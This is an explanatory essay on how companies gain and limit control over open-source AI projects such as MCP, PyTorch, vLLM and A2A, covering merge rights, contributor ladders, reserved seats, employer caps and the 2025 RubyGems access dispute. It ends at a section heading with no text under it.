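# Corporate sponsorship and corporate control in open-source AI projects

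## What there is to control in an open-source project

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and share it. Much of the open-source software behind artificial intelligence began inside one company, and engineers from several companies, some of them competitors, now build it together. Anyone can change their own copy, but each project has only one official version, which users download and other software relies on, and a fairly small number of people decide what goes into it.

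A maintainer is responsible for a project or part of one, and usually has permission to accept changes there. An employer often pays for the maintainer's time. A company sponsor is a company that pays people or gives money to maintain a project or part of one. Many larger projects are hosted by a foundation, a non-profit that holds a project's name and other assets and receives money from members. The foundation that comes up most often in AI is the Linux Foundation, which contains smaller foundations, including the Agentic AI Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation.

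The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, data and applications. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Most programmers use MCP through a software development kit (SDK), here a library for a particular programming language, such as Python or Go. At the same time as Anthropic's donation, Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, gave the foundation Goose, a framework for building and running AI agents on a user's own machine. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, lets agents from different makers find each other and hand over tasks. It joined the foundation in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026), and by October the foundation hosted ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

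Meta started PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) classes it as company-led until its donation to the Linux Foundation. PyTorch now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. So does vLLM, which the University of California, Berkeley contributed. vLLM is a fast, memory-efficient engine for running large language models.

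Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation when it launched. They sell competing AI services, and they cannot all get their way over a shared specification. When competitors share a project, what decides whose wishes prevail?

### From proposal to release

The code for MCP's SDKs is stored on GitHub in repositories, which hold files together with their history. GitHub gives each person one of five roles in a repository, rising from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists what each role permits.

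Proposing a fix requires almost no permission. Anyone who can read the repository may open an issue (a public report of the problem), copy the repository, fix the bug in the copy and open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change. Projects can restrict this, though. Only members of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) GitHub organisation may open pull requests on the specification repository. MCP's *Contributing to MCP* tells everyone else to prepare the change in a copy and ask a member or maintainer to submit it with credit. The SDK repositories set their own rules, and some close any pull request without an assigned issue.

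The next step is review. Anyone may comment, but where a project requires approval before a merge, it must come from someone with at least Write access. Administrators decide how strict review is, because they can protect the branch, or line of development, that holds the official code. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions they can set, which include a certain number of approvals, approval from the "code owner" for the files in question, passing automated tests, and approval of the latest edits by someone other than their author.

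Merging puts a change into the official code. Anyone with write access can merge a change once it meets the conditions, and this permission is called merge rights or commit rights. By default, GitHub's protection rules do not bind administrators, so an administrator can merge a change that nobody has approved unless the project has switched that exemption off. Administrators can also change the repository's settings, control who else has access, and delete the repository or move it elsewhere. The owners of the GitHub organisation rank above the administrators of any one repository and have Admin access to all the organisation's repositories.

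The fix is now in the official code, but most users will not have it until someone publishes a release. For a Python library, that usually means uploading a package to PyPI, the public index Python programmers install software from. PyPI keeps its own list of permissions, which can name different people from the list on GitHub. According to PyPI's *Roles and entities in an organization account*, a collaborator with the "Maintainer" role, which is narrower than the general sense of the word, can upload releases, while an "Owner" can also manage the project and its collaborators. Someone who can merge code but not upload packages has to wait for a colleague to publish a release. Upload rights alone are in principle enough to release a version that no reviewer has seen.

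A change to the protocol itself requires more steps than a bug fix. The person proposing it has to write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) with a working prototype and get the backing of either a working group or the Core Maintainers, the small group that decides the direction of the whole project. The Core Maintainers then review the proposal. The maintainer of one SDK can therefore accept a fix to that SDK but cannot change what all the SDKs have to implement without others' approval.

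### Four kinds of control

Most of the permissions along this path are access rights: merge rights, administrator rights and the right to publish packages. Access is the most tangible kind of control because a computer enforces it. It can also remain unchanged for a time after a project's transfer is announced. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that agents can load, to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. A week later, the code link in the foundation's *Projects* list still led to a repository in Anthropic's own GitHub organisation. GitHub's rules give Admin access to that repository to the organisation's owners, not to the foundation.

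Decision authority is the right to settle disputes and to appoint other people. It rests on written rules and the habit of following them, and the people who hold it are not always the people with access. vLLM's *Governance Process* lets a wider group of committers merge code, but gives the decision to a handful of lead maintainers when the core maintainers cannot reach consensus. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar hierarchy, with Lead Maintainers at the top who can veto any decision. Its Core Maintainers have administrator rights on every MCP repository, but the governance rules direct them to submit changes through pull requests, as outsiders do. GitHub's default settings would let them skip review, so the rule restrains them more than any technical barrier does.

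Legal ownership covers the copyright in the code, the licence, the trademark in the project's name and the web domain where users look for it, and these can belong to different parties. People who contribute to MCP keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone, mostly under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open licence. Copyright in new work is therefore spread among many people and, often, their employers, and a company does not acquire it merely by running the project. A trademark, however, has one owner, who can decide who may use the name and must actively exercise that control or lose it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* argues that there is "an imbalance of control" when one company in a community owns the mark. The Linux Foundation has an interest in this argument because it earns part of its income by holding such marks for projects,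 but the legal point does not depend on that interest.

Paid labour, which determines who has time to do the work, is the least formal of the four. Under the contributor rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a Maintainer is responsible for tests, documentation, planning and the release process in an area, and a Core Maintainer is asked to attend a meeting every two weeks. Few people can keep up such steady work for years in their spare time. An employer who pays for the hours gains no vote, and under MCP's rules Maintainers are to put the project's interests before those of any employer. Still, the employer usually has some influence over which problems its staff work on, and even a feature the deciding group wants will not get written if nobody has time to write it. *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter in the open-source handbook *Producing OSS*, notes that the goals of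 a project's main sponsors usually have a significant effect on how it is organised and run. vLLM drew labour from many organisations early on. When it began its move to a foundation, the project named UC Berkeley and eight companies, including AWS, Databricks, IBM and Snowflake, as active maintainers.

Different parties can control different parts of the same project, as an invented case shows. Alder, a software company, writes a library for reading scanned documents and later gives the library's name and web domain to a foundation. Three people settle disputes about the library, and two of them work for Birch, which sells a rival product. The repository's only administrator is a university lecturer who helped set it up years ago. Cedar, a chip maker, pays four engineers who write most of the new code. An Alder employee still has the only account that can upload the package to PyPI.

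Suppose Cedar wants the library to run fastest on Cedar's chips. Its engineers can write the change, and probably nobody else would bother. The two people at Birch can outvote the third member of the deciding group and refuse it. The lecturer could break the project's rules and merge it anyway, and the group could not stop the lecturer or undo the merge because it has no administrator rights. Alder has no vote and pays for no code, but users will not get the next version until its employee uploads it. The foundation has no say over the code, but if Cedar gives up and publishes its own version, the foundation can stop Cedar from using the library's name.

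### What an open licence guarantees

The licence secures only Cedar's way out. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) sets ten criteria for an open-source licence. The licence must let people redistribute and modify the software, and distribute modified versions under the same terms. It may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so a founding company cannot shut out a competitor and still call the licence open source. Everyone who receives the program gets these rights without having to sign a further agreement.

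None of the ten criteria in the Open Source Definition concerns who reviews changes, who has merge rights or who settles disagreements. A project whose maintainers reject every outside contribution could still meet all ten. The licence also gives no right to the project's name. The definition allows a licence to require a different name for modified versions, and under the Linux Foundation's trademark policy, permission to copy code does not imply permission to use the mark.

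A dissatisfied company can always fork the project, which means starting an independent copy that other people develop under another name. (GitHub also uses "fork" for the temporary copy in which a contributor prepares a pull request, which threatens no one.) Producing OSS emphasizes that this possibility leaves open-source projects without true dictators, because a leader whose followers can copy the whole project and move to the copy has to govern with their consent. It adds that forks are very rare because they are bad for nearly everyone, and that the prospect of one pushes people to compromise well before it happens.

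The argument is correct but incomplete, because the threat to fork is more credible from some parties than from others. To fork a large project, a company needs engineers who know the code and can keep maintaining it, and it has to persuade users to switch to a project with an unfamiliar name. A company that already pays for much of the labour can credibly threaten to do this, but a small firm or a lone contributor with a good idea usually cannot, even though the licence gives them the same rights.

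Forking a protocol brings a further difficulty, because a protocol's value comes from everyone using the same one. By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and data to AI models through the protocol, and Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it. A copy of the specification would work with all of these at first, but each significant change would risk making it incompatible with some of them until their developers agreed to support the change. A company that loses an argument over goose can copy the code, rename it and run it alone, but one that loses an argument over MCP has much more reason to stay and argue its case within the project.

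## How merge and administrator rights are granted and withdrawn

To argue its case inside a project, a company needs people with some standing there. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), people gain standing by climbing a ladder of roles. Soria Parra and Novotny (2026) proposed the ladder in *MCP Contributor Ladder* (SEP-2148), and the project adopted it. David Soria Parra is one of MCP's two Lead Maintainers. He and Novotny wanted to welcome people from outside Anthropic and to prevent "organizational capture", in which one organisation comes to dominate a project. They adapted the structure from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

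These are the four main steps as the Model Context Protocol now applies them. A nominating sponsor is a person who vouches for the candidate, and no money is involved.

| Role | Minimum time | Nominating sponsors | Who approves | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | None | None | Nobody | Can open issues, and pull requests where a repository allows them |
| Member | 2–3 months of active participation | Two Members or Maintainers from different organisations, or one Core or Lead Maintainer | Existing Members, by not objecting within 7 days | Triage rights; can open pull requests on the specification |
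| Maintainer | 6 months as a Member | One Maintainer or Core Maintainer | Core Maintainers | Merge rights in their own area |
| Core Maintainer | 6 months as a Maintainer or in equivalent standing | A majority of Core Maintainers, or none if the Lead Maintainers appoint directly | Lead Maintainers | Administrator rights on all MCP repositories |

Triage rights let a person sort, label and assign issues, but not merge changes. The minimum times add up to eight months for a newcomer to get merge rights and fourteen to become an administrator. Core Maintainers can make exceptions if they give written reasons. Waiting the minimum time does not entitle anyone to promotion. Soria Parra and Novotny defend the waiting times partly on security grounds, because people's patterns of behaviour become visible only over time and giving out privileges quickly is risky.

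A candidate or sponsor makes the nomination by opening a public issue with links to the candidate's work. The sponsors confirm their support there, and anyone can comment for seven days. The approving body then records its decision in the same thread, so outsiders can see who supported each candidate.

Documentation, security work and moderation count as much as code. A future Maintainer must also have led something concrete, such as an SDK or a working group, and must put the project's interests before an employer's. The nomination checklist in SEP-2148 includes evidence of the latter but does not define what would count. The only evidence that could count is probably that the candidate has publicly opposed something their employer wanted.

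### Can a company promote its own staff?

New Members need sponsors from two different organisations, which is the ladder's most direct protection against a company filling the project with its own employees. Soria Parra and Novotny argue that such sponsors show that people beyond a candidate's employer recognise the candidate's work. But one sponsor can be the candidate's colleague, so the rule guarantees only one outside sponsor. A Microsoft engineer could become a Member with the support of one Microsoft colleague and one person at Google.

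The second route removes even that requirement. A single Core or Lead Maintainer can sponsor a candidate, and nothing in the ladder prevents the two from having the same employer. The only remaining check is that existing Members have a week to object. One objection seems to be enough to stop a nomination, though the ladder has no specific procedure for deciding whether an objection is fair. So a company can make its own employees Members if it employs one of the eight Core and Lead Maintainers and no Member objects. A company that employs none of the eight needs an outside sponsor every time.

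Membership alone is of fairly little use to a company, because Members cannot merge. The next promotion matters more, and because the two-organisation rule does not apply to it, a Maintainer can be a colleague's only sponsor. The Core Maintainers then decide, and the ladder does not require them to recuse themselves when the candidate works for the same company. MCP does have such a rule for disputes inside working groups, which must be settled by a Core Maintainer with no affiliation to either side. A company's ability to get merge rights for its own people over other companies' objections therefore depends mostly on how many Core Maintainers it employs, and ultimately on the Lead Maintainers, who can veto the decision.

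The ladder in SEP-2148 also let everyone who already had access keep it. People who joined early, when Anthropic ran the project, therefore never had to meet the sponsorship rules and waiting times that newcomers face.

### From a role to a permission

An approved person has no access until someone changes the project's settings. MCP automates this step through a public repository called "access". Model Context Protocol's *MCP Access Management* explains that the repository contains a file listing people and their roles. Someone edits the file and opens a pull request. When a maintainer merges it, a tool called Pulumi updates the project's settings to match. Pulumi puts the person in the right GitHub teams, which carry permissions on particular repositories, and can also add them to the project's email groups and create a modelcontextprotocol.io email account for them.

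The file is also the official roster of Members, so anyone can look up who has which role. Whoever can merge a change to it can in effect give out access to other repositories. Core Maintainers can do this as administrators. The repository's instructions also explain how to apply changes without going through the public file, by hand from a maintainer's own computer, which requires Google Cloud credentials and a secret passphrase. An owner of the GitHub organisation can also change a team on GitHub's website, though the next automatic update might undo this.

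People can lose access through inactivity. If a Maintainer contributes nothing for six months, the Core Maintainers may move them to emeritus status, which keeps their name in the credits but ends their merge rights. A returning Maintainer must repeat the project's security and governance training to regain those rights. Members can lose their status after three months of inactivity. Lead Maintainers review Core Maintainers who have taken no part in decisions for six months. Inactive people keep their access until someone acts to remove it. The project can also revoke a role for breaches of its code of conduct after a review, though the ladder does not specify what form the review takes.

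Under the inactivity rule, people must keep working on the project to keep their access, and for many of them that work is paid. Although a company does not own its engineer's merge rights, the project may withdraw them after six months if the company moves the engineer to another product, unless the engineer keeps contributing in their spare time.

### PyTorch: from Facebook's button to a list of approvers

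The Model Context Protocol project lists PyTorch among the projects with a structure similar to its own. In PyTorch, each module maintainer looks after one part of the code. Core maintainers oversee the module maintainers and administer the GitHub organisation, and a lead core maintainer decides when the others cannot agree. When Soumith Chintala decided to step down as lead, the core maintainers voted to give the role to Alban Desmaison, as they announced in PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*.

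For years, though, only employees of Facebook, now Meta, could complete a merge, regardless of these titles, because the public PyTorch repository had to match Facebook's internal one. Facebook ran its own services on the newest PyTorch code, and a tool copied changes between the two repositories. Edward Yang, a core maintainer then employed by Facebook, wrote in *The PyTorch open source process* (ezyang, 2021) that "someone at Facebook has to actually push the green button". Nine other companies, including NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft, had people working on PyTorch at the time.

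An outside PyTorch maintainer who wanted to merge an approved change had to leave a comment for a bot, which alerted an engineer on duty at Facebook. According to the project's archived notes for maintainers, the engineer would merge the change after "only cursory review", ideally within a few hours. The arrangement had a practical purpose and may never have stopped a change that Facebook disliked, but an outside maintainer's approval had no effect until a Facebook employee acted on it.

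PyTorch began to remove this dependence in 2022, one part of the code at a time. *Add GitHub merge rules (#71514)* let changes in three areas enter the GitHub repository before Meta's copy. Each merge rule links a set of files to the people who may approve changes to them. When someone asks a bot to merge a pull request, it finds a rule that covers the changed files, then checks that a person named in the rule has approved the change and that the required tests have passed. PyTorch later added more rules, and *Add linalg related changes to merge rules* gave approval rights to linear algebra experts at Quansight, a software consultancy, partly to test how well the new process worked for outsiders.

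PyTorch's *Move merge rules to yaml (#84065)*, which changed the format of the merge rules file, shows all 21 rules that existed at that point. Most let named individuals, who could be specialists from outside Meta, approve changes in one area, but two covered every file in the repository. One of these named four core maintainers, and the other, labelled "superuser", named "metamates", a GitHub team of Meta employees. Anyone on that team could approve changes to the rules file itself, so in principle a Meta employee could have approved an edit that added or removed approvers. PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized (#82736)* also made the file the authoritative list of maintainers, on the grounds that it "actually defines permissions".

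An older version of PyTorch's governance page stated that only Facebook employees could trigger a commit, even though it also described PyTorch as a Linux Foundation project. The statement about commits was probably out of date, since the merge rules already allowed outside approvers for parts of the code.

Outside maintainers no longer need someone at Meta to merge a change. When people without special access submit changes, PyTorch assigns each pull request to a maintainer with write permission, and these maintainers work for more than one company. The final step is a comment telling the bot to merge. In *mergedog*, ezyang (2026) describes a tool that takes an outsider's approved change through the automated tests so that a person can then write that comment. Meta's internal systems are still part of the process, however. According to a warning to programmers in Meta's merge script for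 ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch for phones and other small devices, Meta's internal tools use the functions that read the merge rules. Meta therefore seems to have run an internal process alongside the public one, with the same list of approvers.

Modules can set their own rules for choosing maintainers. For the group that builds and tests PyTorch, PyTorch (2026) requires a candidate to have made at least six commits, including one in the past six months. Someone then opens a pull request to add the candidate to the maintainer list and merge rules. It must stay open for two working days, and it normally needs at least three more votes for than against from current maintainers, with no objections. A productive engineer could meet these conditions in weeks, and none of them concerns employers. PyTorch (2026) listed five active maintainers for the group in June 2026. At least two of them, Desmaison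 and Nikita Shulga, worked for Meta when PyTorch announced Desmaison's promotion to core maintainer. If three of the five had the same employer, they could supply all the votes a colleague needed, though either of the other two could still object.

Anyone in the PyTorch community can propose removing a maintainer. The core maintainers decide, excluding any with a conflict of interest, and must explain their decision publicly. Each module sets its own limit on how long a maintainer may be inactive. Turnover can be high over a few years. Of the ten people the early merge rules named as approvers for the code that trains models across many machines, four were still active maintainers of that code by June 2026 and six were emeritus.

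### vLLM: a private vote and a public list

*Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that programmers merged 1,918 changes into vLLM in June 2026, or 64 a day. No small group could review that many, and vLLM's *Committers* lists 46 active committers, the people with merge rights.

Any vLLM committer can nominate someone by writing to a private mailing list. The other committers discuss the nomination and vote, then have two weeks to raise further concerns. The lead maintainers decide contentious cases. They also set up the new committer's GitHub permissions, while the new committer opens a pull request to join the public list of committers. vLLM's governance page sets no minimum time and does not require support from a second organisation. Nominees are judged on achievements, such as a design that shaped the project or long responsibility for a subsystem. Past committers have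 submitted about 30 or more substantial pull requests and carefully reviewed about ten from others.

MCP's nominations are public from the start, while vLLM's become public only after the committers have decided. Privacy lets people speak frankly about a candidate, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the candidate's coworkers decided the vote.

Merge rights also reach further in vLLM. An MCP Maintainer can merge only in their own area, and PyTorch's bot checks who approved a change against the files it affects. A vLLM committer has write access to the whole repository. The people responsible for the affected code should review a change, but the written rule requires only one committer's approval, so a specialist in Intel chips could approve a change to the scheduler at the centre of the engine. Lead maintainers can merge trivial or urgent fixes directly, and they can override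 test failures unrelated to the change.

Committer status belongs to individuals, and the public list leaves out their employers, though a few are easy to find. Two active committers have "redhat" in their GitHub names, after Red Hat, the software company owned by IBM. The PyTorch Conference (2026) programme lists Nicolò Lucchesi as working for Red Hat and Patrick von Platen for Mistral AI, and both names match committers' accounts. Von Platen maintains support for Mistral's own models. Kevin Luu, who reported the June figures, works for Inferact, which several of vLLM's creators founded. He appears to be the committer in charge of vLLM's testing infrastructure.

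Other committers' areas of responsibility are weaker evidence of who employs them. Six maintain support for chips from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Google. Those companies have an obvious reason to pay for the work, but an engineer elsewhere might do it because their employer uses the chips. Counting the committers each company employs would require researching each committer individually.

vLLM also lists nine emeritus committers who are no longer active. Its governance page has no fixed period of inactivity and no procedure for removing someone against their will, so the decision presumably falls to the lead maintainers, who manage the permissions.

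### Access outside the repository

A person who loses merge rights may keep other kinds of access. MCP's "access" repository manages GitHub teams, email groups and email accounts. Its description does not mention package registries, the project's domain registration, or Discord, the chat service where maintainers hold many discussions. Someone has to manage each of these separately, so a former SDK maintainer might still be able to upload packages after leaving the GitHub team.

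MCP's Lead Maintainers have administrator rights over all the project's infrastructure, so their access is broader than that of Core Maintainers. Control of the domain is especially sensitive because the official documentation and the project's email addresses both depend on modelcontextprotocol.io. Anyone who could redirect the domain could send users to a different website and receive maintainers' mail.

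Control of a project's discussion channels can also matter for decisions. MCP requires maintainers to record all decisions, and the discussion behind them, on Discord. The role gives Community Moderators no say over code, but they can warn, mute or temporarily ban people there. A single Core or Lead Maintainer can both sponsor and approve a new moderator, who only needs to be a Member already. vLLM's private mailing list matters more, because committers choose new committers there. The lead maintainers control who joins the list.

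### A funder and the maintainers of RubyGems

A dispute outside AI shows how a funder's wishes can affect access. RubyGems, the standard package installer for the Ruby programming language, downloads packages from RubyGems.org, Ruby's counterpart to PyPI. The non-profit Ruby Central runs that service and had paid for some of the maintainers' work. In September 2025 it took control of the GitHub organisation containing the installer's code, and several long-standing maintainers lost their access.

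Ellen Dash, one of those maintainers, called this a hostile takeover in a public statement. By Dash's account, another maintainer made a Ruby Central employee an owner of the organisation on 9 September and removed the existing maintainers. Ruby Central reinstated them a few days later, then removed them again on 18 September. Joel Drapper, a Ruby developer, reported that Shopify, the e-commerce company, had threatened to withdraw its funding unless Ruby Central took full control. Drapper added that Ruby Central could hardly afford to refuse, because it had already lost $250,000 a year from another sponsor, the software company Sidekiq.

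Ruby Central defended the change as a security measure. It said that it was responsible for a service many companies relied on, that attacks on package registries were increasing, and that it wanted to restrict administrator access to people who had formal agreements with it. Freedom Dumlao, a member of its board, said that Ruby Central had to introduce stronger controls by a deadline or lose funding, but that the purpose was to protect the service.

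Drapper and Dumlao agree that funding depended on a change in who had access. They disagree about the motive, though a real security concern would not rule out a wish for control. Years of service did not protect the maintainers, because one owner of a GitHub organisation can remove everyone else. Ruby Central later reported that it had not changed the password for its main account with Amazon Web Services, which hosted RubyGems.org, so a maintainer it had removed from GitHub could still access the servers. In October 2025 the team that develops the Ruby language took ownership of the repositories, while Ruby Central kept running the package service.

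## Seats for people, seats for companies, and limits per employer

MCP's Core Maintainers decide who gets merge rights, so a company that employs several of them can do a lot to get those rights for its own engineers. To deal with this risk, some projects treat a seat on the deciding body as belonging to the person who holds it, others give seats to named companies, and others limit how many members may share an employer.

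### Who owns a seat

Individual membership means that a role belongs to a person, who keeps it after changing employer. Under the governance rules of Model Context Protocol (MCP), membership is individual and has no term limit, and no company has a reserved seat. If an MCP Core Maintainer moves from Microsoft to Google, Microsoft has no right to name a successor. PyTorch's rule is worded almost identically. PyTorch also separates technical decisions from business ones, so that no person or company can "buy their way into" the project's technical leadership.

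A reserved company seat belongs to the company, which chooses who sits in it. For example, the governance file of Agent2Agent (A2A) gives one seat on its technical steering committee each to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company can appoint one employee as a voting member and can remove or replace that person. The file sets no term length.

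A2A's committee oversees all technical matters and votes on who becomes a maintainer, so the companies' representatives ultimately control merge rights. Each representative has one vote. A meeting needs half the members present, and most decisions need a majority of those attending, so three companies could make most decisions at a meeting of four. An electronic vote needs five of the eight members.

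The companies intended this arrangement to be temporary. The governance file calls it a "startup phase" and leaves the committee to choose a lasting method, such as elections or seats for subproject leaders. The new method should take effect 18 months after the project began, unless the committee picks another date. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) reported the project's formation on 23 June 2025, so the 18 months end on 23 December 2026. It lists seven founding companies. IBM is the eighth company on the committee, probably because it merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. When A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation a year later, the announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), promised governance that no single participant controls but did not mention any change to the seats.

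### Limits per employer

An employer cap limits how many members of a deciding body may work for the same company. Several other projects have copied the cap used by Kubernetes, whose contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. Under Kubernetes' election rules, no company may have more than one-third of the seats, which means at most two. Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025) lists two members from Google, the most the cap allows, and one each from Microsoft, Red Hat, Minimus, DaoCloud and Defense Unicorns. Google's two seats and Red Hat's one came up for election again in 2026.

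Anyone with enough recent contributions to Kubernetes can vote, so a company with a large team has many voters, but the cap limits how many seats it can win. If a company's candidates win more seats than the cap allows, those with the fewest votes lose theirs. A company can also exceed the cap between elections, because a member changes jobs or one company buys another. Enough members must then resign to bring the company back within the cap. If too few are willing, the company loses all its seats and Kubernetes holds special elections. When it is unclear whether two members share an employer, for instance because one works for a subsidiary, the uninvolved members decide.

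Kubernetes also restricts companies during election campaigns. A candidate needs endorsements from eligible voters at three different employers, though candidates who can vote may endorse themselves. Employers may not solicit votes for their staff, and candidates may not campaign under a company's brand.

Kubernetes' election rules cap an employer's seats only on the steering committee, which deals with budgets, project rules and access to repositories. The project's charter tells the committee to delegate all technical responsibilities to special interest groups. MCP's Core Maintainers and A2A's committee decide technical questions themselves, so a cap on either group would affect the content of a protocol more directly.

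Other projects have adapted the idea. OpenFeature, a standard for switching software features on and off, uses Kubernetes' wording on job changes. *Governance changes* announced a limit of two steering members per employer for Knative, which runs applications on top of Kubernetes. This limit was looser, since two members made up 40% of the five-seat committee. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes, includes employer limits in its template for projects that want an elected committee.

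The rule has also come up outside software projects. PeeringDB is a database that internet networks use when arranging connections with each other. In April 2026, its members discussed whether the internet exchange operator DE-CIX might gain too much influence over the board. Wodarek (2026), in *Risk of excessive DE-CIX influence on PeeringDB*, suggested Kubernetes' cap as a model. Another member wanted a limit of one director per organisation but said he would happily vote for either candidate.

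Kubeflow, a set of tools for machine learning on Kubernetes, gives the five seats on its steering committee to individuals rather than their employers, and limits how many members can come from the same organisation. When Velichkevich (2024), in *Add Kubeflow TOC Charter*, proposed a second committee for technical matters, a colleague asked whether it should have the same limit, and Velichkevich agreed to add one. According to Kubeflow's 2026 list, the steering committee's members work for Apple, Wiz, Red Hat, DHL and NVIDIA. Graner (2025), in *Kubeflow KSC Election Process will begin on 13 October 2025*, also required candidates to be able to act neutrally whatever their company, which is much harder to check than who employs them.

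ONNX, a common format for trained AI models, described an election process in 2020 in which contributors voted, but the project combined the votes of everyone at a member company into one. This limit on votes would not in itself stop two people from the same company from winning seats, though in practice the membership has been varied. The five committee members for 2024–25 came from Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Intel and AMD.

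### Why MCP chose individual membership

MCP introduced its governance model in July 2025, five months before Anthropic donated the protocol. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (SEP-932; Soria Parra, 2025) gives three reasons for tying membership to individuals, but each is only a line long and leaves most of the reasoning unstated.

The opening premise is that decisions should put the protocol's integrity before companies' interests. Individual membership helps with this only if people behave differently when their seat is their own. That is plausible up to a point, because an employer that cannot recall a member has one fewer way to punish a vote it dislikes. But the employer still pays the member's salary, decides on promotions and can assign the member to other work. If the member then stops taking part, MCP may withdraw the role.

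Soria Parra also wanted to prevent any single organisation from capturing the project. Individual membership helps, because a company cannot claim a seat for founding the project, joining the foundation or depending on the protocol. But a company could still gain control if it hired people who already have seats, or if the Lead Maintainers appointed more of its staff.

The remaining reason is continuity, since the project keeps members and their knowledge when they change employers. This follows directly from the rule and needs no assumption about how people behave. But letting members keep their seats when they change jobs also works against the aim of preventing capture, because a company that hires a Core Maintainer gains an employee in the deciding group.

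### Hidden employers or company delegates

GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, treats its committee members as individuals too. According to GraphQL's *Elections*, all the members could be "hired by a single company tomorrow" and the technical committee would still be valid. Voters could at least respond, since half the seats come up for election each year, and the project asks them to keep a diversity of interests in mind. In MCP, the Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who do not face elections.

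Individual membership can hide who employs the members instead of limiting how many seats an employer holds. MCP's official list of Core and Lead Maintainers gives only names, so readers have to look through announcements and profiles to find out where they work. Kubernetes, Kubeflow and A2A publish employers next to the names. MCP could easily do the same without changing who has a seat. That would make employers visible, but a company could still accumulate seats.

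The main argument for individual membership is that reserved seats turn engineers into delegates. If an A2A committee member votes against their employer's wishes, the employer can replace them. This leaves the member little freedom to be persuaded by a colleague from another company, even when the colleague is right on a technical point. Reserved seats also favour the companies that were there at the start. More than 150 organisations back A2A, but only eight have a vote. An engineer at one of the others can become a maintainer but, under the startup rules, cannot join the committee, however good their work is.

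Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer and Core Maintainer of MCP, has described its meetings as being between individuals rather than company delegates. "I don't meet with Anthropic, I meet with David," he said in GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, and he made the same point about Google and "Che", presumably Che Liu, a former Core Maintainer. The remark is more credible because Cooper works for one of Anthropic's main competitors, although it appeared in an article celebrating MCP's donation. It is good evidence that the members get on, but weaker evidence of how they vote when a proposal would help one employer at another's expense.

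Reserved seats also prevent a company from gaining votes by hiring committee members. Google started the A2A project but has one of the eight votes on the A2A committee, the same as SAP. If Google recruited Microsoft's representative, Microsoft would appoint someone else and Google would still have one vote.

### Den Delimarsky's move to Anthropic

A member of the group that makes MCP's decisions has already moved from one competitor to another and kept his role. Den Delimarsky was a principal engineer at Microsoft when he became a Core Maintainer. He co-wrote the part of the specification on authorisation, which controls what data and tools an agent may use on someone's behalf, and led the November 2025 release. He was still at Microsoft when Anthropic donated MCP that December. AI Engineer's *Den Delimarsky (DEVDIV)* dates his move to Anthropic to January 2026. In April he became a Lead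 Maintainer alongside Soria Parra.

In this case the rule provided the continuity Soria Parra wanted, because MCP kept an author of its authorisation rules, who has continued to develop them. If the seat had belonged to Microsoft, the company could have given it to an engineer who had to learn the subject first.

The result is less reassuring on capture. Anthropic gained a member of the deciding group by hiring someone who already belonged to it, and MCP's rules did not require anyone to approve or review the change. By April both Lead Maintainers worked for Anthropic. Delimarsky's expertise is enough to explain why Anthropic wanted him, and the rules would have allowed a Microsoft employee to become a Lead Maintainer. But the balance between the companies shifted, whatever the motive.

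Under A2A's rules, Microsoft would have appointed another employee to Delimarsky's seat, and Anthropic would not have gained a seat. Under Kubernetes' cap, he could have kept his seat only if Anthropic employees held no more than a third of the seats, or if enough of his new colleagues resigned.

Microsoft was unrepresented only briefly. On 23 January 2026, Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) announced that Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft was joining the Core Maintainers, along with Peter Alexander of Anthropic and Kurtis Van Gent of Google. Inna Harper and Basil Hosmer were leaving. The announcement credited McCaffrey with reviewing and helping to write proposals on governance and on how MCP carries messages, but did not present her as anyone's replacement. In April, Model Context Protocol added Clare Liguori of AWS in the same post that announced Delimarsky's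 promotion.

### The eight people who decide

The Core Maintainer group has eight members, including the Lead Maintainers. MCP's 2026 announcements and GitHub's article are the sources for the employers named below.

| Person | Role | Employer | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic | – |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic | Left Microsoft in January; became Lead in April |
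| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic | Joined in January |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft | Joined in January |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google | Joined in January |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | AWS | Joined in April |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI | – |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Unconfirmed | – |

At least three of the eight work for Anthropic, and Carleton may be a fourth. No other company is known to have more than one. Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI have one each, which looks like a committee with company seats, although MCP has no rule that would produce this. The Lead Maintainers may be trying to include the largest companies that use the protocol, or these companies may have the engineers who do the most work on it.

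### What a bloc could decide

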